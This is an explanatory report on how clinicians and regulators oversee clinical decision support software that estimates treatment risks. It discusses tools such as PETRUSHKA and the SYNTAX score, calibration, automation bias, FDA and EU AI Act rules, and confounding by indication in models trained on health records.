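# Human oversight of clinical decision support that estimates treatment risk

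## What these systems estimate and what the clinician is asked to oversee

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient when a decision is being made. Early versions date from the 1970s, and many now run inside the electronic health record or on a web page beside it. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes programs that follow rules written by people, such as a rule that warns against combining two drugs, from programs that derive their output from data by statistics or machine learning. A learned model can estimate, for each available treatment, how likely the patient is to die, suffer a complication or stop taking the drug. The clinician still chooses the treatment. Human oversight means that the clinician can, in practice, understand the output, question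 it, reject it and stop using the system. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which it sets out in its own legal terms.

### One use, from data entry to outcome

*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes PETRUSHKA, a web tool for choosing an antidepressant once a patient and clinician have agreed to start one. The patient fills in questionnaires on details such as age, symptoms and earlier treatment, and can then select the side effects they most want to avoid. The clinician enters the patient's other medicines and physical illnesses, and can exclude drugs that the patient's history rules out.

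The model's developers used the primary-care records of 187,757 patients in England taking fluoxetine to model how a patient with given characteristics fares after eight weeks on the drug. They then used data on about 40,000 participants in 130 randomised trials of antidepressants to estimate how much better or worse each other drug does than fluoxetine. Adding the two estimates gives the patient's predicted symptom score on the other drug. To predict the chance of stopping that drug, the model multiplies the patient's odds of stopping fluoxetine by the odds ratio from the trials. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of stopping fluoxetine, which is odds of 0.43 to 1. If trial data put the odds of stopping another drug 1.2 times as high, the patient's odds on it are 0.51 to 1, a chance of 34%.

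The tool shows three drugs on screen, each with up to five blue dots for how strongly it is recommended and with numbers and bars for the predicted chance of five side effects. The clinician can also see predictions for all 30 side effects in the model. Each drug's name is hidden until someone selects that drug. The clinician and patient discuss the options and agree on a drug, and the clinician then prescribes it and records the choice. The randomised trial designed to test the tool has a target of 504 participants, and its main outcome is whether patients are still taking the same drug eight weeks later.

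These systems have a back end, where the model runs, and a front end, the screen. The clinician works only with the front end, which shows the estimate as a percentage. The clinician cannot tell from that percentage alone whether the health records had gaps or whether the trial participants were a poor match for the patient.

### Baseline risk, treatment-specific risk and recommendation

*Benefits of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a literature review, lists estimating a risk and recommending a treatment as separate functions of these products. Risks come in two forms, which clinicians can easily confuse.

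Baseline risk is the probability of an outcome under usual care, with no particular treatment specified. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate it for cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, over ten years. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the equations for invented patients with average risk factors. The estimate for a woman rose from 0.3% at age 30 to 17.4% at 79. The 2025 American blood-pressure guideline recommends starting medication at 7.5%, a level that the estimate passed at age 68 for a woman and 63 for a man. British clinicians use another baseline risk score, QRISK, to decide when to offer a statin, with a threshold of 10%. *Making predictions under interventions* points out that such scores guide the choice of treatment but do not estimate how the treatment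 will change the patient's risk.

Krishnan and colleagues state that the PREVENT equations, which estimate baseline risk, cannot be used to predict how risk changes once treatment begins. At the same blood pressure, a patient already taking blood-pressure drugs gets a higher estimate than an untreated one, because people who take these drugs have usually had higher pressure, or had it for longer. A clinician who ticked the "treated" box to show a patient the benefit of starting treatment would therefore see the estimated risk go up.

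Treatment-specific risk is the probability of a stated outcome within a stated time if this patient receives a stated treatment. *10 Years of SYNTAX* describes the SYNTAX score II 2020, which estimates the ten-year risk of death after stenting and after bypass surgery for a patient with complex coronary disease. The absolute risk difference is the difference between these two risks, in percentage points. *Impact of established cardiovascular disease on 10-year death after coronary revascularization* applied the score to 827 patients for whom the two procedures had, on average, similar results at ten years. Predicted mortality was higher with stents for 614 of them and lower with stents for 213. With patients ranked by predicted difference, the procedure with lower observed mortality changed about 49 places later than the procedure with lower predicted mortality. For patients between those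 two points, the score favored one procedure and the smoothed observed results favored the other. Ranking patients cannot establish whether a predicted difference is caused by the treatments or reflects the kinds of patients who received them.

A recommendation names or ranks treatments. Researchers at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* calls a proof of concept, to recommend treatment for sepsis, the organ failure that can follow infection. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that they trained it on data from 17,083 intensive-care patients using reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the actions with the best long-run score. For every four hours of a patient's stay, the program assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of intravenous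 fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure. By the time the clinician sees these doses, they already reflect someone's decision about what counts as a good result.

PETRUSHKA shows treatment-specific risks and a recommended ranking of treatments on one screen. The risks are predictions that later outcomes can support or contradict. The ranking also depends on a judgment about which outcomes matter most.

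### Two drugs and the patient's weights

In an invented example, drug A carries a one-year risk of 2% for stroke and 6% for serious bleeding, while drug B carries risks of 4% and 3%. Among 1,000 patients, choosing A over B would mean 20 fewer strokes and 30 more serious bleeds.

| Per 1,000 patients in one year | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 20 | 40 |
| Serious bleeds | 60 | 30 |
| Total, if a stroke counts the same as a bleed | 80 | 70 |
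| Total, if a stroke counts as three bleeds | 120 | 150 |

A patient who dreads both events equally does better with B. One who would accept three bleeds to escape a stroke does better with A. The balance tips where a stroke counts as one and a half bleeds, since 20 × 1.5 = 30. Nothing in the risk model supplies that weight, and a better model would not supply it either: the four percentages could be exactly right and the choice would still be open. (The sum is crude. It treats every stroke as equally bad and leaves out cost, convenience and everything else a patient might care about.)

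Software that ranks treatments has to weight the outcomes it compares. In the first version of PETRUSHKA, the developers gave a third of the weight to improvement in symptoms, a third to the chance of staying on the drug and a third to side effects. The patient's answers determine only how the side-effect third is divided among the different side effects. A patient desperate enough to get better to accept almost any side effect cannot shift weight from side effects to symptoms, so the drug that suits them best may rank second or third. A clinician who knows how the ranking works can correct for this in conversation, but the dots alone don't show the problem.

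### When the estimate itself is off

The quality of a risk estimate depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed ones, so in a well-calibrated model about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who do not. Researchers often report it as a C-index, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model can have one property without the other. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, notes that a model may discriminate perfectly and still assign probabilities that are all too high or all too low.

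Calibration matters a great deal for choosing between treatments. If drug A's true bleeding risk is 8% but the screen shows 6%, the model might still rank patients perfectly from least to most likely to bleed. But A would cause 50 extra bleeds per 1,000 patients instead of 30, and the tipping point would rise from 1.5 bleeds per stroke to 2.5. A patient who considers a stroke as bad as two bleeds would choose A on the displayed figures and B on the true ones.

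Published checks of real scores have found reasonably good discrimination and calibration. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested PREVENT on data representing 172.9 million Americans in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* and found moderate-to-strong discrimination and calibration. In a Japanese registry, the SYNTAX score II 2020 reached a C-index of 0.72 for five-year mortality, with a calibration slope of 0.92 (1 is ideal), though it somewhat overestimated deaths in the quarter of patients at highest risk. The score was less reliable for small differences between treatments. Where it predicted a gap of less than 4.5 percentage points between stents and surgery, the observed gap was 2.1 points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.4. For those patients, a display that listed the treatment with the lower predicted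 risk first would suggest a preference that the registry did not confirm.

An explanation is information meant to show why a model gave its output. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which cover the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. MySurgeryRisk, a tool for estimating the risk of complications after an operation, gave local explanations by listing the three patient features that contributed most to each prediction. Such a list can reveal a wrong input, but it cannot show that a risk estimate of, say, 6% is correct, because the same kind of list can be produced for a badly calibrated model.

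### Following the output and going against it

Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, leads to errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no advice came. The clearest numbers come from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, so the study shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias but not how often it affects them in daily practice. For errors of omission, the paper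 cites ten readers who found a median of 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but a median of 39% when an AI system had failed to mark them.

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both terms assume that someone can tell whether the advice was right. In mammography, a biopsy or later follow-up usually shows this. Treatment advice is harder to judge. With drugs A and B, the advice "give A" is right for one patient and wrong for another with identical risks. This difficulty may be part of the reason researchers have studied treatment less. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 88 concerned diagnosis and 26 concerned treatment decisions or planning. Only four of those 26 judged success by what happened to patients.

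An override is a clinician's decision to act against the system's output. The term fits recommendations best. When the screen shows only the four percentages, a clinician can disbelieve them, but choosing B isn't an override because the system hasn't recommended a treatment. Hospitals can count overrides of a ranking, but Sánchez warns against drawing strong conclusions from the count. A low count may mean that clinicians accept the rankings without scrutiny, but it may also mean that the model is accurate, the cases are easy, or the workflow gives clinicians no chance to disagree.

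### What oversight of one decision has to achieve

For an individual patient, the clinician's tasks are to notice a wrong estimate, add facts that the model lacks, apply the patient's values, and take responsibility for the decision.

Clinicians can notice a wrong estimate when the error is large. For one of Krishnan and colleagues' invented patients, a 50-year-old woman with otherwise average values, ten-year risk rose from 1.4% to 8.2% as systolic blood pressure rose from 90 to 200. One mistyped reading could therefore put her over the 7.5% threshold for medication. A clinician who has just measured her blood pressure can catch that mistake if the screen shows the reading used in the calculation. An 8% risk displayed as 6% is harder to notice because neither figure looks odd.

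A model may lack a fact because nobody entered it or because its developers left it out. PETRUSHKA's models omit emotional blunting, a side effect that Ostinelli and colleagues acknowledge is significant for patients. If a patient stopped an earlier antidepressant because of it, the most relevant risk does not appear on the screen, and the clinician has to raise it. The clinician also has to ask about the patient's values, because a weight such as "one stroke is as bad as three bleeds" does not exist until somebody asks for it.

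Answering for the decision means being able to give reasons for it afterwards. Sánchez writes that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, Daniel Sokol advises doctors to have reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system produced it, and to write them down. A signature on the order does not meet that standard, and a clinician who has not carried out the other three tasks will have few reasons to record.

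### Oversight of the system over time

Even a careful clinician treats too few patients to detect a modest error in calibration. A clinician who gives drug A to 50 patients in a year should expect three serious bleeds if the risk is 6% and four if it is 8%, and a difference of one bleed could easily be due to chance. Among 1,000 patients the expected numbers are 60 and 80, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The hospital or the developer should therefore check the risk estimates, because they can pool data from many patients.

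When nobody does that work, a poor model can stay in use for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns of sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. The validation that Sánchez cites covered 38,455 hospital stays, whereas each clinician had seen the alerts one patient at a time. It found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

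Performance can also change after a system goes live, as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a study by researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, examines whether the calibration of a model already in daily use had changed for particular groups of patients since deployment, and how the model performed after recalibration. A check like this needs recorded outcomes, and side effects often go unrecorded. PETRUSHKA's developers found that side effects were not reported accurately or comprehensively in their primary-care database, so they had to estimate those risks from trials alone. A health service would have the same problem if it tried to check the side-effect percentages on the screen against its own patients.

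## What regulators require of the display and of human review

American and European regulators both rely on clinicians being able to check what the software displays. In the United States, a developer can keep some decision support out of medical-device regulation by letting clinicians review the basis of its advice. In the European Union, the AI Act will require developers of high-risk medical software to design it so that a person can oversee it. The United States also requires health-record companies to disclose how predictive tools work, until 28 December 2026.

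### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion. It replaced a version of 6 January, which the FDA corrected by deleting leftover wording about time-critical decisions from two pages. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria, each of which turns on its intended purpose:

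1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
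4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by its inputs. A single blood-pressure reading or potassium result is medical information, while an electrocardiogram trace, a genetic sequence or a stream of glucose-sensor readings is a signal or pattern. Software that analyses a signal or pattern is still a device, even if the screen explains the result well. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device, so there is some doubt about whether tools that patients and clinicians use together, such as PETRUSHKA, are devices.

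Software classed as a device can still be sold, but it must meet the FDA's requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The FDA lists the guidance as final, but only the criteria are law. The advice on how to meet them is not binding, and a developer may meet them another way.

### Support for a judgment, and the single answer

Under criterion 3, software may inform a professional's judgment but may not replace or direct it. Software that gives a ranked list of treatments for glaucoma meets the criterion. A program that estimates the likelihood of poisoning from a patient's digoxin level, and indicates the antidote for those at high risk, does not, because it gives a specific directive in an urgent situation. By that standard, PETRUSHKA's three ranked antidepressants seem to inform judgment, while the AI Clinician's single dose of noradrenaline seems to direct it.

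When only one option makes clinical sense, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives just that option and meets the other criteria. The agency applies this policy, called enforcement discretion, to several risk estimates as well, although a risk estimate names no option. These estimates have weaker legal protection than a ranked list of options, because Congress excluded such lists from the definition of a device, whereas the FDA could change its enforcement policy in its next guidance.

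The agency marks the limits of its discretion with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA continues to regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Death and complications 90 days and one year after lung transplantation, for planning and shared decisions | Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
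| One care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| One antibiotic, from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same recommendation with added analysis of spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The antibiotic pair differs in its inputs and the other three differ in urgency, but none differ in accuracy. The FDA also does not distinguish here between baseline risk and treatment-specific risk. The one-year risk of death after a lung transplant is treatment-specific, but a patient deciding whether to have the operation also needs to know the risk without it. A tool could fit the agency's description, including the part about shared decision-making, and give only one of these two risks.

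### What independent review calls for

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide the following, in plain language:

- The intended use, the intended professional user and the intended patients.
- The inputs, with instructions for obtaining them, their relevance and the data quality they need.
- The general method and the development data, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the data represent their own patients.
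- The results of clinical validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or highly variable.
- Facts about the patient at hand that bear on the output, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The last item has to appear in the output itself. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests showing the facts most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available.

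Two worked examples describe nearly identical products that rank approved drugs by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer version is not regulated as a device because it supplies the full study reports with a short summary of each study's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient, gives the basis of the ranking and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression version is a device because it doesn't supply the full reports or identify the best-matching studies or the drugs' warnings.

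PETRUSHKA, a British tool, is close to the depression example and shows why this test fits a learned model poorly. A developer could link to the reports of all the roughly 130 trials the model draws on, but a clinician with ten minutes would not open them all. The developer could not narrow the list to a few matching studies either, because the model pools the trials to produce each patient's figures.

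A third example, closer to machine learning, is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The software fails criterion 4 because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it took from the record, how independent the validation data were, how the cases were distributed, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. So the FDA expects some explanation of the individual output as well as a description of the model.

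The agency's list does not mention calibration, so a developer could report a validation study with a good C-index and omit calibration. The list also does not mention how the developer separated a treatment's effect from clinicians' reasons for choosing it, though a conscientious description of the method might include this.

### Why urgent use fails

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when urgent action is needed. For automation bias it cites a 2004 conference paper from aerospace engineering, so its argument is based more on reasoning about time than on clinical measurements.

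The agency's reasoning is partly sound, since a clinician treating septic shock will not stop to read about a validation cohort. But the agency infers the time available for review from the kind of decision, not from how long the clinician actually has. For example, a ten-year risk estimate may appear in the last two minutes of a busy appointment. In the worked examples for cancer drugs, depression and mammography, the agency stipulates that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence, but the examples do not describe how a developer would confirm this.

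### What changed from 2022

The previous guidance dated from 28 September 2022. The law firm Katten, in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, describes the new text as more detailed, with additional examples and enforcement discretion. Lawyers differ on how much the policy changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered the changes more than minor and found it unusual that the FDA had not sought public comment. Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), saw no fundamental deregulatory shift, since many of the old policies remain. Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), called the updates incremental.

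The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score or probability for a specific disease as a specific output, which failed criterion 3 and made the software a device. In 2026 the FDA extended enforcement discretion to some of these products. The 2022 guidance also ruled out time-critical use under criterion 3. The agency now objects to such use under criterion 4, citing the time needed for review, although it still cites both criteria in many of its worked examples.

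### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its high-risk rules to AI in products that need third-party assessment under certain EU safety laws. One of these laws is the medical-device regulation, which requires such assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions. The American exclusion gives developers an incentive to make review possible, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, even for urgent uses.

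The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. It must design the system, including the interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during intended use and foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or both.

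The Act then lists what the person in charge of oversight must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **Understand and monitor.** The person must be able to grasp the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. For the SYNTAX score II 2020, that would include knowing that small predicted gaps between stents and surgery were unreliable in the Japanese registry.
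- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which describes clinical decision support exactly.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** An interface could, for instance, warn clinicians not to use PREVENT's "treated" box to see the benefit of starting a drug.
- **Disregard the output.** The person must be free to leave the system unused, or to override or reverse its output, in any particular situation.
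- **Intervene or stop.** The person must be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For a risk calculator this matters less at the bedside than in the hospital's power to withdraw a badly calibrated model.

A final paragraph, which demands confirmation by two people, concerns remote biometric identification and not treatment decisions.

Article 26 separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authority is easy to overlook. A junior doctor who understands the model but needs a consultant's permission to depart from it has little authority. Neither article sets a share of wrong outputs that the overseer must catch. A provider can satisfy the duty on automation bias by making clinicians aware of the bias, even if this does not change what they prescribe.

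### The date for medical devices

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the law firm CMS. The more widely reported date, 2 December 2027, applies to stand-alone systems in areas the Act lists separately.

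A system already on the market by August 2028 is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. The European Union applies that date to the first unit of a given type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a treatment-risk tool in July 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

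The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. This power does not cover the hospital's duties under Article 26. The Omnibus also loosens the original Act's training requirement. Providers and hospitals must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

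A separate proposal could change which law sets the oversight duties, as well as when they apply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the medical-device rules that, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, would make those rules the primary framework for AI in devices. The Omnibus made a similar change for machinery. It moved machinery to another part of the Act's annex, where the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly, and told the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, device law would set the oversight duties for clinical software and the date they take effect. Until lawmakers adopt such a change, medical devices remain in their current part of the annex and the date is still 2 August 2028.

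### The end of the American disclosure rule

The American disclosure rule, known as HTI-1, applied to health record systems certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals and doctors need certified systems to avoid cuts in some Medicare payments. By the end of 2024, these systems had to offer "source attributes" for decision support. The attributes listed in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) include the developer and funder, the output, the intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and any use of demographic or social data. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version on the screen, by drilling down or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and developers to show them the source attributes.

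A year later the agency proposed to drop the requirement, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The proposal, which covered many other parts of certification, drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criteria unchanged.

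ONC published its *HTI-5 Final Rule* on 28 October 2026, with effect from 28 December. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes the duties to support source attributes, give users access to them, and manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC kept many other requirements that it had planned to remove. It presents the changes as a way to reduce developers' compliance costs. Developers may still publish the information, and hospitals can demand it by contract, so Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals and practices to review their agreements. Hospital and clinician groups had objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification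 Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

ONC based its reasoning partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosed information. These reports are weak evidence of how often clinicians looked at it, since they come from the companies that bore the cost of disclosure. They are even weaker evidence of whether disclosure was useful. Clinicians may have ignored the information because it sat behind a link, because it did not help with the patient in front of them, or because a hospital committee had already read it for them. A committee that reads a description of the training data once, before buying the tool, can protect thousands of patients even if few clinicians read it.

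### Will the clinician review it?

The FDA's fourth criterion, Article 14 and the source-attribute rule share the assumption that a clinician who has the right information and is free to disagree will review the output before acting on it. ONC has now repealed the source-attribute rule, partly because clinicians did not seem to be doing this. In the same year the FDA, part of the same government department, kept independent review as a condition of exclusion, but it could not have dropped the condition because Congress wrote it into law.

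There is a reasonable case for the assumption. Clinicians have long worked from textbooks, trial reports and guidelines that no device regulator approved, and the law leaves it to them to judge whether the evidence fits the patient. They also have information that the software lacks. Every other check depends on disclosure, because nobody can notice that a model's trial participants were 30 years younger than the patient unless the developer gives their ages. Regulators could hardly examine every risk calculator before its release, and trying to do so would delay useful ones.

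Legal scholars have questioned whether people can do what such rules require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to perform the oversight functions the policies assign to them. He added that the promise of oversight can then make a faulty tool look acceptable. Green studied government decisions, and doctors have more training and usually more freedom than officials processing claims. But doctors face the same difficulty when a check requires data they don't have, as checking calibration does.

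*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that lawmakers often require a human without settling which role the human should serve, such as correcting errors, justifying a decision or taking the blame for it. A clinician may be suited to one of these roles but not another. For example, a doctor who cannot detect a badly calibrated risk estimate can still sign the order, and so take the blame for an error that only the developer or the hospital could have found.

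Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The FDA comes closest to this in one sentence of its guidance, where it says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets criterion 4. Such a test could measure how many clinicians notice a wrong input or an ill-matched patient on the screen, but the guidance does not require one.

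## What a treatment-specific estimate means and when it misleads

When a screen gives a 20% risk of death on drug A, the clinician will probably read it as a forecast that about 20 of 100 patients like this one would die if all of them took A. Many models instead estimate the share who died among similar patients whose doctors chose A. The two figures can differ widely, and can even make different drugs look safer, yet the screen would show either one as a percentage beside the drug's name.

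### The risk a decision needs

To choose between two drugs, a clinician needs to know the risk of death under each. Statisticians write the risk under treatment a as P(Y^a = 1 | X = x). X stands for the patient features in the model, such as age and blood pressure, and x for this patient's values. Y is the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. The superscript a marks the outcome that a patient would have under treatment a, whether or not the patient receives it. The expression is the share of patients with features x who would die if they all received a.

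A model fitted to health records in the usual way estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a), the share who died among patients with features x who received treatment a. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) argue that most models proposed for guiding treatment estimate only this, and that developers should produce "predictions under interventions", which estimate P(Y^a = 1 | X = x), the share who would die if all patients with features x received a.

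The two risks are equal if three conditions hold. Consistency requires that patients recorded as receiving treatment a got the same treatment that is labeled a on the screen. It fails if "drug A" in the old records includes doses that nobody now prescribes. No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same recorded features, clinicians' choice of treatment was unrelated to how patients would have fared on a. This condition fails when clinicians choose a drug because of something that affects the outcome but is missing from the model. Overlap requires that some patients with each set of features received each treatment.

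Without unmeasured confounding, the patients with features x who received a are representative of all patients with features x, so P(Y^a = 1 | X = x) = P(Y^a = 1 | X = x, A = a). By consistency, Y^a equals the recorded outcome Y for patients who received a, so the right-hand side equals P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a). Overlap ensures that some patients with features x received a, so this probability can be calculated.

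### Confounding by indication in numbers

Suppose a hospital has treated 500 severe and 500 mild cases of a disease, and its records omit severity. Drug A is better than drug B for everyone. Among severe patients, 40% die with A and 50% with B, and among mild patients, 8% die with A and 10% with B. Clinicians can see who is severely ill, and they give A to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

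| | Given A | Deaths on A | Given B | Deaths on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

A model trained on these records has only the bottom row to learn from, so it would show a risk of 33.6% with A and 18% with B. But if all 1,000 patients took A, 240 would die (24%), and if all took B, 300 would die (30%). B would therefore appear safer by 15.6 percentage points when A is actually safer by 6. This is called confounding by indication. Severity, the clinicians' reason for choosing A, also raises the risk of death. The error results from the clinicians' good judgment. If the hospital had assigned the drugs at random, its records would have shown roughly 24% and 30%.

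Checking calibration would not expose the problem, because the model predicts that 33.6% of patients on A will die, and 33.6% of them do. A validation study at the same hospital would confirm both figures as long as clinicians kept choosing drugs the same way.

If the records included severity, the analyst could calculate the risk separately for severe and mild patients, then average the results in proportion to their numbers. For A, that is half of 40% plus half of 8%, or 24%. Partial information about severity may not be enough. Suppose a blood test identifies 70% of the severe patients, wrongly flags none of the mild ones, and plays no part in the choice of drug. The model would now be right for patients who test positive. The other 650 patients include 150 severe and 500 mild cases, and their recorded death rates would be 25.5% on A and 12.8% on B, while the true risks for that group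 are 15.4% and 19.2%. The model would therefore still recommend B to these 650 patients, who are most of the total, even though A is safer for them as a group.

A model from the PREDICT study, which used primary-care data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, shows this pattern. Van Geloven and colleagues used it to estimate a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. When they changed only the medication entry to "none", the estimate fell to 8%. They think the most likely reason is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model omits, led doctors to prescribe the drug and raised the patients' risk. PREVENT's "treated" box has the same problem if a clinician uses it to compare treatment with no treatment.

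### Leaving treatment out does not solve the problem

Developers sometimes avoid the need for a treatment variable by studying only patients who had the treatment. A review that van Geloven and colleagues cite found 58 studies of models that predict outcomes on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such models have no data on how patients fare without ECMO, so they can't compare outcomes with and without it. Their data also come from patients whom doctors had already judged suitable.

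Other developers pool all patients regardless of treatment, which gives only a baseline risk. In the 1990s, researchers developed models of death from pneumonia so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One algorithm rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals had treated them intensively, so sending them home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

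Adding more predictors can also cause harm if some of them are consequences of the treatment or habit being studied. In an analysis of more than 17 million British adults, current smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and this probably hid part of smoking's harm. Its developers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, French policy-makers nearly excluded smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

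Explaining the output would not have helped in either case. A list of influential features for a pneumonia patient could correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a clinician might take this as a reason to give less treatment. More data and more flexible algorithms do not remove the bias either, because a larger set of records made in the same way omits the same reasons.

### Sepsis advice and the missing patients

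Problems with overlap were especially clear in early attempts to learn sepsis treatment from intensive-care records. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard reinforcement-learning method to the records of 19,275 patients. Like the AI Clinician, their program chose doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline, for each four-hour period of a stay. It received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if not. For patients with the most severe organ failure, it tended to recommend minimal treatment.

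Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had almost no equally sick, untreated patients for comparison, so the method ranked no treatment higher based on poor outcomes with treatment and very little data on outcomes without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) had already acknowledged that there were few data on the sickest patients and that relying on its model for them might be unwise.

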